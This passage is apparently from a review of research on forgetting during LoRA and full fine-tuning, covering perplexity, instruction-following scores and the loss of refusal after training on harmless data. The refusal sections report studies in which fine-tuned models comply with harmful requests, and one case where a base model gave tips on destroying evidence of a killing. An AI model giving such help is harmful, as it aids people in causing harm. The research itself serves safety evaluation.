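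Two further measures compare these relationships directly. Gram distortion measures how much the angles between pairs of activation vectors have changed. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the overall similarity of the two sets of activations, with 1 meaning that they match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Across 20 fine-tuned models, the correlations with forgetting were:

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
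|---|---|---|
| Procrustes residual | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Gram distortion | 0.485 | 0.361 |
| CKA | −0.761 | −0.711 |

These correlations are encouraging but easy to overrate. Huang and colleagues calculated them from 160 measurements, eight from each model, and measurements from the same model are not independent. PiSSA was also an extreme case, with an average residual of 0.438 at one of the tested modules, compared with 0.181 for LoRA and 0.128 for orthogonal fine-tuning. A few such extreme points can raise a Pearson correlation considerably, which may be why the rank correlations are lower. Full fine-tuning had a smaller residual (0.164) than LoRA at that module but caused slightly more forgetting on average, so the residual doesn't rank every pair of methods correctly by forgetting.

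The size of the shift in a layer's output isn't enough to predict forgetting. In one layer, the squared shift, relative to the squared size of the output, was more than six times as large with orthogonal fine-tuning as with LoRA. Yet the orthogonal models lost an average of 11.20 points on the general tests, compared with 15.70 for the LoRA models. This fits the idea that rotating the activations together does less harm than changing how they are arranged relative to one another.

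### The same number of steps with little loss

The main adapters of Ashkboos and colleagues, which showed no measurable loss, were trained for 781 steps in batches of 256 examples. Four epochs on the 50,000 mathematics examples of Huang and colleagues, also in batches of 256, come to 781 steps too. The length of training therefore can't explain why Huang and colleagues found large losses while Ashkboos and colleagues found almost none.

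Much else differed, including the model, the task and the effective step size, which was 32 times smaller in most of the successful headline configurations. Training on reasoning alone doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ashkboos and colleagues added a larger model's reasoning to the training answers, MMLU-Pro scores tended to rise slightly, in one configuration from 0.622 to 0.639. They report these configurations regardless of whether each passed the retention tests, so this result is less affected by selection than the scores of their five original winning configurations. However, their reasoning traces were fairly short, so they are much less likely to teach a model to overrun a limit of 1,024.

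### Perplexity on ordinary text

Unfinished answers don't affect perplexity, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text. Curth and colleagues measured perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2 after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models to work out family relationships. Each training example was a short story ending in a question, such as who Juan is to Kenneth, and the loss counted only the one-word answer. They trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 stories for 20 epochs. The table gives the results for training on stories with up to ten relationships.

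| Model | Answer perplexity after LoRA | WikiText-2 before | WikiText-2 after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1.2 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 1.2 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 1.1 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 1.0 | 14.2 | 14.5 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 1.6 | 23.5 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1.1 | 14.6 | 137.3 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 1.1 | 10.7 | 20.7 |
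| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1.0 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

Three of these models had an answer perplexity of 1.1, close to the perfect value of 1, so a developer who looked only at the family stories couldn't have told them apart. On Wikipedia text, perplexity hardly changed in one of them, nearly doubled in another and rose more than ninefold in the third.

Curth and colleagues think the difference between the families probably comes from where they placed the adapters. In GPT-2 they adapted only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values for attention, while in Pythia they also adapted the matrix that writes attention's output back into the model. They didn't test this explanation by using the same placement in both families. Placement also can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in all four Pythia models and the damage still shrank sharply with model size.

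Full fine-tuning pushed WikiText-2 perplexity above 1,000 in every model. LoRA's large advantage in this comparison may partly reflect the learning rate. Curth and colleagues used 2×10⁻⁴ for both methods, about seven times the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found for full fine-tuning on other models.

More recent measurements cover newer models and a range of ranks. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only been pretrained, on a mixture of school mathematics, instructions in Hausa and some translation from Czech. They adapted one matrix in each layer and measured perplexity on fixed samples of Wikipedia text and computer code.

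| LoRA rank | Training perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | Code perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.10 | 13.6 | 3.93 |
| 16 | 5.42 | 13.8 | 3.95 |
| 128 | 4.61 | 14.2 | 4.01 |
| 256 | 4.45 | 14.7 | 4.07 |
| 512 | 4.38 | 15.5 | 4.18 |
| 896 (the maximum) | 4.77 | 19.6 | 5.82 |

Sawada and Goyal don't list the base model's perplexity alongside these results, but it was probably close to 13.0, the Wikipedia perplexity they measured after using TinyLoRA to train a single parameter for the whole model. If so, perplexity rose by about 5% at rank 4, 19% at rank 512 and 51% at rank 896. Between ranks 256 and 512, the model learned only a little more but forgot noticeably more, much as the theory of Marchetta and colleagues would predict for an adapter with more rank than its task requires.

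At the maximum rank, LoRA could also forget more than ordinary training of the same matrices. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both methods reached a training perplexity of about 3.98, but Wikipedia perplexity was 18.5 with LoRA and 13.9 with ordinary training. An adapter of this size is no longer low-rank and has more trainable parameters than the matrices it modifies, so the result is weak evidence about LoRA as most people use it. It suggests that splitting an update into A and B doesn't protect the model unless the rank is low.

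Sawada and Goyal suspect that the harm comes from a high-rank adapter using its directions unevenly. They measure this by effective rank, which equals the nominal rank when the update's singular values are all equal and falls towards 1 when one dominates. At rank 512, the effective rank was only 265. A training penalty that raised it to 474 lowered Wikipedia perplexity from 15.5 to 14.5, while training perplexity stayed similar. But at rank 896, a different method that limits the size of the update helped nearly as much as the penalty, so the cause may be the size of the strongest directions as much as the uneven use of the rest.

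On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the results again depend on the recipe. They range from increases of about 1% or less, which Li and colleagues found with LoRA on code, to a near doubling, which Xie and Alanwar found with a mathematics adapter on Mistral-7B.

### What perplexity catches and misses

Perplexity is good at detecting damage to the whole model. Every token in the test text contributes to the score, so even small changes show up, and the result doesn't depend on a limit on output length or a program that extracts the answer. An increase from 14.6 to 137.3 clearly shows that a model has become much worse at predicting English.

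Small increases are much harder to interpret. Suppose one token in 500 depends on a particular kind of fact, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of the correct token there from 0.9 to 0.01. The average loss rises by ln(90)/500, or 0.009, and perplexity by 0.9%. The model has lost nearly all of these facts, but the increase is smaller than the one Li and colleagues measured on Llama.

Perplexity can also rise when no knowledge is lost. If a model trained on mathematics moves 5% of its probability at every token from ordinary words to mathematical symbols, perplexity on ordinary text rises by 5.3%, six times the rise from the loss of the facts. Yet the model's first choice of word need not change anywhere, and it could answer every factual question as well as before.

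Which method appears to forget less also depends on the text used to measure perplexity. In Sawada and Goyal's comparison at rank 896, PiSSA had a higher perplexity than LoRA on Wikipedia (21.6 compared with 19.6) but a lower perplexity on code (5.16 compared with 5.82). Sawada and Goyal report no accuracy on factual or reasoning tests, so their results don't show how many correct answers a model loses for a given rise in perplexity.

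## Losses in instruction following

A fine-tuned model can stop answering in the form users ask for even when it predicts ordinary text almost as well as before. O'Neill and colleagues found that instruction following eroded when they trained for more than about two epochs. Narrow training data puts this ability at particular risk because all the prompts call for the same form of answer.

### How one form of answer carries over

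Suppose a developer trains an adapter on four-option science questions whose answers are all single letters. Before training, the model starts its reply with an option letter 50% of the time and otherwise writes a sentence such as "The answer is C". When it starts with a letter, it picks the right one 80% of the time. The correct letter therefore has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. If the model learns to always start with a letter, the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22, even though the model has learned no science.

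A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions could learn to answer with a letter only when the prompt has options, or after every prompt. Both habits reduce the target loss equally, because every training prompt has options. The broader habit may also be easier to learn. Gröger and colleagues matched LoRA's accuracy by adding one fixed vector at each layer, whatever the input, which would push replies to unrelated prompts in the same direction.

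Including an instruction in the training prompts doesn't help if the instruction never changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy on their target tasks with an instruction about the answer's format before each question. A model that ignored such instructions could still get full marks, because the instruction always asked for the format the model had learned.

Suppose a user gives the science model a news article and asks for a three-sentence summary in French, and the model replies "C". Target validation misses this failure because the validation set has no such prompt, and the model's score on science questions may be the best of the training run.

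### How IFEval scores a reply

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing in a given language, staying under a word limit, using certain keywords, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. They attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to simple requests, then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541.

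Sentence counts in IFEval use "at least", "around" or "at most", so the user's request might be reworded as "at least three sentences in French". The table shows how IFEval would score four replies, assuming the language detector doesn't mistake a single letter for French.

| Reply | In French | At least three sentences | Whole prompt | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "C" | No | No | Fail | 0 of 2 |
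| An English summary of three sentences | No | Yes | Fail | 1 of 2 |
| Three French sentences about something else | Yes | Yes | Pass | 2 of 2 |
| A French summary of three sentences | Yes | Yes | Pass | 2 of 2 |

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model follows every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions it follows, so it is usually higher. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% at the prompt level and 83.57% at the instruction level.

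Those are strict scores, which apply the check to the reply as the model wrote it. For loose scores, the program also tries the check after removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks used for bold and italic text, or any combination of these. The reply passes if any of the eight versions passes. This raised GPT-4's scores to 79.30% and 85.37%. Zhou and colleagues introduced loose scoring so that replies wouldn't fail because of openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass replies that should fail, such as one that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed.

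If the gap between strict and loose scores widens after fine-tuning, this suggests that the model is adding habits from the training data to replies that are otherwise correct. For example, a model trained on support tickets might add a signature after every reply. It would then fail a strict check for an exact closing phrase but pass the loose one, if the signature takes up only the last line.

A model that answered "C" to every prompt would still score above zero on the instruction-following test, because that answer has no commas, stays under every word limit and avoids most forbidden words. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a stricter version that scores a reply as zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other instructions it satisfies.

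A model can also lose one skill completely with little change in its total score. According to *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), only 31 of the 541 prompts require a language other than English, so a model that lost the ability to switch languages on request would lose at most 5.7 points. The developer of the science model would need to check the score for language instructions separately, and that score would be only a rough estimate because it is based on 31 prompts.

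### What IFEval leaves out

IFEval doesn't check whether a reply is correct or useful, so three French sentences about the wrong subject pass if the prompt asks for three sentences in French. It also leaves out instructions that need judgement to check, such as a request for a funny tone.

Each IFEval test consists of one prompt and one reply, so IFEval can't detect a model that keeps to a word limit in its first reply but exceeds it by the third. The tests also have no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. IFEval therefore won't detect when a support model stops following a system-prompt rule against promising refunds. Because Zhou and colleagues removed contradictory instructions, IFEval doesn't measure which instruction a model follows when the company's and the customer's conflict.

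Other tests fill some of these gaps. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists tests with several turns, long inputs and other languages. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two more, IFBench and FollowBench. IFBench has 58 types of constraint that a program can check. FollowBench covers content, situation, style, format and examples, and uses a strong language model as judge.

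### LoRA results by answer format and type of instruction

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on datasets with different answer formats. ARC and BoolQ call for a single letter or word, while others contain worked solutions. Training on ARC and BoolQ led to similarly short answers even to unrelated prompts, in this case requests for harmful information. The researchers measured coherence by the perplexity GPT-2 assigned to the replies, and inspected replies from the checkpoints with the highest perplexity. They attribute the problem to overfitting to the restricted answer format, though accuracy on the target task was generally still highest at the last epoch.

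The opposite failure occurred in *GRADE* (2026), which trained LoRA adapters to label the quality of AI tutors' replies. With thinking mode on, so that the model reasoned before answering, one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22. The model left its reasoning empty and wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems instead of giving labels. The untuned model failed to give a readable label only 1–2% of the time in the same mode, so thinking mode alone didn't cause the failure. Adding training examples brought the score back to 0.72 and eliminated the unreadable answers. A developer who validated the first adapter with thinking mode off would have missed the failure, even though it affected the target task.

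*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) breaks the change down by type of instruction. An adapter trained on instruction data raised Qwen3-8B's score on a numerical test from 0.133 to 0.632 but lowered its prompt-level IFEval score from 0.250 to 0.143. Compliance with language instructions fell from 0.5 to 0, and the model included required keywords less often. It got better at avoiding commas and using a letter a given number of times.

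This breakdown is too uncertain to show which instructions are most at risk. The scores match 7 and 4 successes out of 28 prompts, so the whole decline may come from three prompts, and the fall in language compliance from one. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since Ashkboos and colleagues measured 0.843 for Qwen3-8B. A different version of the model or a fault in the evaluation could explain the difference. Zou repeated the comparison with other models and random seeds, but reports most results as the numerical gain minus the IFEval gain, which doesn't show how often IFEval scores fell.

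Zou's results on other tests were mixed. On IFBench, the instruction adapters lowered three models' scores by 1.0 to 2.7 points. FollowBench scores rose for all three, but two had started at exactly zero, which again makes the evaluation look doubtful. Zou concludes that developers shouldn't assume an adapter labelled "instruction-tuned" follows checkable instructions better, and that advice holds even if the measured losses are mostly noise.

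Two studies suggest that variety in training data matters. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that carefully selected subsets of instruction data improved results on knowledge tests, but the full dataset was best for IFEval. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama 2-Chat 7B became worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, but not on a fifth. The decline is therefore common, but suitable data can prevent it.

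### Models trained to reason

Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-following models from which they were trained:

| Base model | Reasoning model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38% | 78.74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 80.96% | 58.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03% | 57.11% |

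All three lost more than eleven points. These losses are large, but Fu and colleagues mention no adapters, and the runs were probably full fine-tuning.

They also trained four smaller Qwen models, again without mentioning adapters, and tested them on 420 mathematics problems with added constraints. Supervised training on 18,000 worked solutions lowered the share of prompts in which Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint from 15.95% to 7.86%. Reinforcement learning without those solutions lowered it to 10.48%, or to 14.52% with a small extra reward for using the markers that set off the reasoning. Supervised training lowered the other three models' scores by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, or six to nine prompts, so the strongest evidence from these runs comes from Qwen2.5-7B.

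The loss may be partly because a long chain of reasoning separates the user's instruction from the final answer. Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less often when they reasoned for longer. One of their experiments varied the maximum reply length during reinforcement learning. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while mathematical accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a limit of 8,000, compliance fell to 14.29% and accuracy rose to 39.82%.

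Ashkboos and colleagues used LoRA to train a model on a larger model's reasoning, with little effect on its IFEval scores. When they trained adapters on summaries of that reasoning instead, scores were about two points lower, although the ranges across random seeds overlapped. They ran these tests with thinking mode off, so no long chain of reasoning came between the instruction and the answer, and their results don't rule out the problem that Fu and colleagues describe.

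Models may also ignore instructions about the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six released reasoning models the same constraints for either their reasoning or their final answers. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% in their answers. None wrote its reasoning in JSON or in capital letters when asked. The study compared reasoning with answers from the same model, not a model before and after training, so the models may never have had the abilities they seem to lack.

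### Is the ability gone or only unexpressed?

When the science model answers "C" to a request for a French summary, it may have lost the ability to write one, or it may still have the ability but not use it after this prompt. A low IFEval score could result from either. If the adapter is unmerged, the developer can always recover the ability by switching the adapter off, so the practical question is whether the model can still use the ability with the adapter on.

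**Changing the prompt** is the easiest way to test whether an adapted model can still follow instructions. Fu and colleagues repeated the user's constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, although the share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could therefore obey many constraints that it had ignored. Fu and colleagues didn't compare it with an earlier version, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training had hidden the ability. A new prompt that works shows that the adapted model has the ability, but one that fails doesn't rule it out, because another prompt might work.

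The developer could also put a few examples of French summaries in the prompt. A good summary of a new article would show that the adapted model can still summarise in French, but the model might be imitating the examples rather than following the instruction. To find out, the developer can keep the French examples and ask for two sentences in Spanish. A model that still writes three sentences in French can summarise but isn't following the instruction.

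A related test is to write the first few words of the reply, such as "Cet article", and let the model continue. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training a model to apply its knowledge to a task mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If that is right, a model that has learned to begin with a letter might still write a good summary when given a different beginning.

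Brief retraining can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a new model facts about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 other people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

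To find out whether the old facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, and the facts couldn't be guessed, so the model must have kept them. They call this apparent loss spurious forgetting, and distinguish a model's knowledge from its task alignment, which is its ability to apply that knowledge to a task.

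Their result is strong evidence for facts but is harder to apply to instruction following. A model can't infer an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, but it can learn to obey word limits from a few hundred examples, whether or not it knew how before. Better scores after retraining might therefore reflect new learning. A more convincing test would retrain the model only on instructions about length and then test it on instructions about language. It would also give the same retraining to a model that never learned to follow instructions. If the fine-tuned model improves much faster than that model, it probably kept part of the ability.

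**Removing part of the weight update** requires no new examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a simple model of how new facts can hide old ones. They represent the input for each fact as

k = √c·μ + √(1−c)·e,

where μ is a direction that all facts share, e is specific to one fact, and c sets how much they have in common. At first, training on new facts moves the hidden states of all the old ones by roughly −cδ, where δ is the average slope of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the slopes agree and δ is large. The model then favours that part of the vocabulary everywhere, but the differences between the old facts survive. If the new answers are spread across the vocabulary, the slopes largely cancel.

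Training on single-letter answers fits the first condition unusually well because all the answers come from a handful of tokens. The theory would predict that much of the ability that seems lost early on is only hidden, although Palit and colleagues studied facts and didn't test answer formats.

They tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, by teaching it new facts and tracking its recall of old facts whose answers didn't overlap with the new ones. Recall of the old facts fell. When they subtracted the strongest singular direction from each weight update, the model recalled most of the old facts again, while subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. Some loss remained after the edit and grew as training continued. They attribute this loss to slow damage to individual facts. The paper doesn't mention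 adapters, but a developer could make the same edit to BA.

A customer who asks for a French summary and gets "C" doesn't benefit from the model's ability to write one, even if that ability is intact. The remedy depends on the cause. If repeating the instruction works, the customer can try that, and the company can build the repetition into its prompts, at some risk to accuracy. If only retraining works, the customer can do nothing, and the company has to retrain the model or send such requests to the base model.

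## Losses and changes in refusal

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after training on data that never calls for refusal. Support tickets are mostly requests that staff answered, so an adapter trained on them gets thousands of examples of helping and few or none of declining. The company is less likely to notice this loss than a missing French summary, because most customers never ask for anything harmful.

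### Early results on harmless data

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned them for one epoch on ordinary instruction data. The datasets were Alpaca, about 50,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. The researchers also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images.

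The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
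| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs used full fine-tuning, and OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of epochs, so none of these results is evidence about adapters in particular. But Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama with three parameter-efficient methods, and the harmfulness rate rose to 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with a trained prefix.

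The comparison that makes adapters look worse than full fine-tuning is unfair, because the adapter runs used batches of 16 examples and the full fine-tuning run in the table used batches of 128. When Qi and colleagues also used batches of 16 for full fine-tuning, the rate was 23.6%, close to LoRA's. Raising the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ at that batch size roughly doubled that figure, to 46.4%. Batch size and learning rate therefore mattered much more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

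Longer training on Alpaca didn't raise the harmfulness rate overall. After one, three and five epochs, the rate was 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% for Llama. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitted models also become worse at carrying out harmful requests. If so, the lower rates don't mean that the models had started refusing again.

How they prepared the data also matters for comparisons with later studies. To imitate a developer who takes no precautions, they searched for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. The unfiltered datasets might have done less damage. Adding 250 safety examples to the filtered Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%.

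### Why refusal might be fragile

One explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose the base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Almost every answer in the fine-tuning data begins by directly answering the request. If training makes direct openings ten times as likely relative to refusals, whatever the prompt, the odds fall to 19 to 10 and the model refuses only 66% of the time. Its behavior on harmless requests seems unchanged because it already answered them directly.

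*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for this explanation but doesn't test it. Adding safety examples helps, which is consistent with the explanation, but almost any explanation would predict that. A better test would be to measure how much fine-tuning changes the probability of each token in refusals written by the base model. If the explanation is right, the change should be large for the first few tokens and small for the rest.

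Another explanation is that refusal relies on a small set of directions in the hidden states. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, put k such directions into a matrix B₀, as perpendicular columns of length 1. For a harmful request with hidden state h, they measure

refusal signal = ‖B₀ᵀh‖

alignment = ‖B₀ᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

If h has length 10 and its components along two refusal directions are 3 and 4, the signal is 5 and the alignment is 0.5. If fine-tuning reduces those components to 1.8 and 2.4 but leaves the length at 10, the signal falls to 3 and the alignment to 0.3. The model may then answer a request that it used to refuse. The directions can also rotate, so Asif and Mohammadi Amiri re-estimated them at later checkpoints and compared them with the originals.

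They found that the signal weakened and the directions turned as harmful compliance rose. But the training data was harmful, so training pushed directly against refusal. Harmless data might not move the same directions.

Some closer evidence comes from models that take spoken input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three such models on harmless speech. Afterwards the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but the late-layer activity that leads to refusal had weakened. This supports the idea that refusal has its own fragile mechanism. The finding may not carry over to text models, because the audio models had learned to refuse mainly from text, and Roh and colleagues think that fine-tuning a text model also damages its ability to recognize harmful requests.

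Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They compared the resulting weight updates with those that produced two reference models, one with extra safety training and one deliberately made unsafe. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily in the direction of the unsafe reference and hardly at all in that of the safe one. When Qwen was trained on Dolly, its safety score, assigned by a model trained to rate answers, fell slowly from about 5 to 4 during most of that movement and then dropped below 1.

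The steady movement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unsafe reference and the harmless runs both came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safe reference came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Two supervised runs might move the weights in a similar direction simply because both teach the model to answer directly. A third reference model, trained on other harmless answers, would show how much of the movement was related to safety.

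The remaining explanation is that some harmless training prompts resemble the prompts from safety training. The two produce similar inputs inside the model, so an update that encourages answering the harmless prompts also affects the safety prompts. Wang and colleagues again take this from earlier work. Their own experiments show only that the choice of data matters a great deal. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.4% to 77%. The sets weren't random samples, so a developer who picks examples at random should expect much less variation.

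Roh and colleagues measured closeness to harmful content rather than to safety training data. It predicted the damage fairly well in two of their models and poorly in the third. Of these explanations, the one based on internal directions has the most direct evidence under benign training, but much of that evidence is about audio. The explanations could all be partly right, since a change in a few internal directions could alter the first tokens.

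### Harmful answers at the most accurate checkpoints

Qi and colleagues used recommended settings and did not choose checkpoints by performance on a target task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured safety at the checkpoints that a developer would probably keep. They trained LoRA adapters for four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used five datasets: a subset of Alpaca, GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

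The four LoRA settings combined a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either all linear layers or only the attention query and value matrices. Each pairing of model and dataset had twenty checkpoints, for a total of 400.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts: 1,200 from two BeaverTails collections, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified every answer. The harmfulness rate here is the share of answers it marked unsafe, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Alpaca has no standard accuracy score, so the table covers the other four datasets and gives the rate at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

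| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Accuracy on the target task rose in all sixteen cases, while the harmfulness rate rose in eleven and fell in five. On BoolQ, the 1B Llama model's accuracy rose from 42.1% to 87.3%, and its harmfulness rate nearly doubled. On GSM8K, the 4B Qwen model's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, and its harmfulness rate fell by more than two thirds. A developer who saw only the accuracies couldn't have told which of the two models had become less safe.

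Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. With 1,840 prompts, a rate of about 7% has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the 8B Qwen model's rise of 0.2 points on GSM8K is too small to distinguish from chance.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy was usually highest in the last epoch, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint tended to avoid the least safe ones. However, O'Neill and colleagues' models often scored lower on IFEval, which tests instruction following, when trained for more epochs. The same training length may therefore not suit both safety and instruction following.

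### One-letter answers that count as harmful

The two largest rises in the table are probably measurement errors. After training on ARC, models answered the safety prompts with single letters, as they had on ARC, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this when they examined one Qwen 4B checkpoint in detail. If most of the 8B model's answers were also single letters, most of the 658 answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe contained nothing a user could act on.

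In one example, a user claims to have killed a friend and asks how to destroy the evidence. The base version of Llama 8B declined at first but then gave tips on cleaning up, and Llama Guard marked the answer as unsafe. After training on BoolQ, the model answered "FALSE", which Llama Guard also marked as unsafe even though it contained no harmful content.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this happens because such answers are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For Qwen 4B, checkpoints with less coherent answers tended to have higher harmfulness rates. The researchers recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety. A model that answers every request with a single letter has lost its ability to write a reply, which is a different failure from no longer refusing harmful requests.

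The fault also makes the BoolQ results doubtful, including the rise from 9.4% to 17.1%, because training on BoolQ can cause one-word answers too. It could make refusal appear to be lost when it isn't, or hide a real loss. If Llama Guard accepts a one-word answer as safe, a model that never refuses can get a low harmfulness rate, as might have happened with the 4B Qwen model's 5.2% after BoolQ training.

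The GSM8K and Science10k rows are less likely to mislead, since both datasets teach the model to write out its reasoning. The harmfulness rate rose in four of those eight cases and fell in the other four. No rise exceeded 1.9 points. The two large falls, of 18.6 and 12.9 points, were both in the model that started at 27.0%. On these tasks, the most accurate LoRA checkpoints show little sign of a general loss of safety.

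### Different prompts and judges

The choice of prompts can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful. After Llama 8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its harmfulness rate was well below the base model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts that Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose because their intent was clearly harmful.

The choice of judge can also determine whether a model appears to become safer or less safe. For the Alpaca models, Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used the SORRY-Bench classifier, which judges whether an answer complies with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can respond helpfully without saying anything dangerous. Between the first and last epochs, the 1B Llama model's harmfulness fell while its compliance rose overall. The two measures agreed more closely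 for larger models, perhaps because those models wrote more coherent answers.

Results from Qi and colleagues shifted in the same way. They retested their Alpaca models on 520 requests from AdvBench and used a keyword search to classify the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 20.2%, compared with 31.8% in the main test, and Llama's was 5.2%, compared with 16.1%. Both the requests and the judge changed, so it isn't clear which lowered the rates. In both tests, the rates differed from those of the base models in the same direction.

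Judges needn't be perfect to be useful, but their errors need to stay about the same before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%

This is too high, but the base model's rate is too high by the same amount, so the two rates can still be compared. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the style of the answers, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones in the new style. The measured rate becomes 14%, and the model seems much less safe although it gives as many harmful answers as before.

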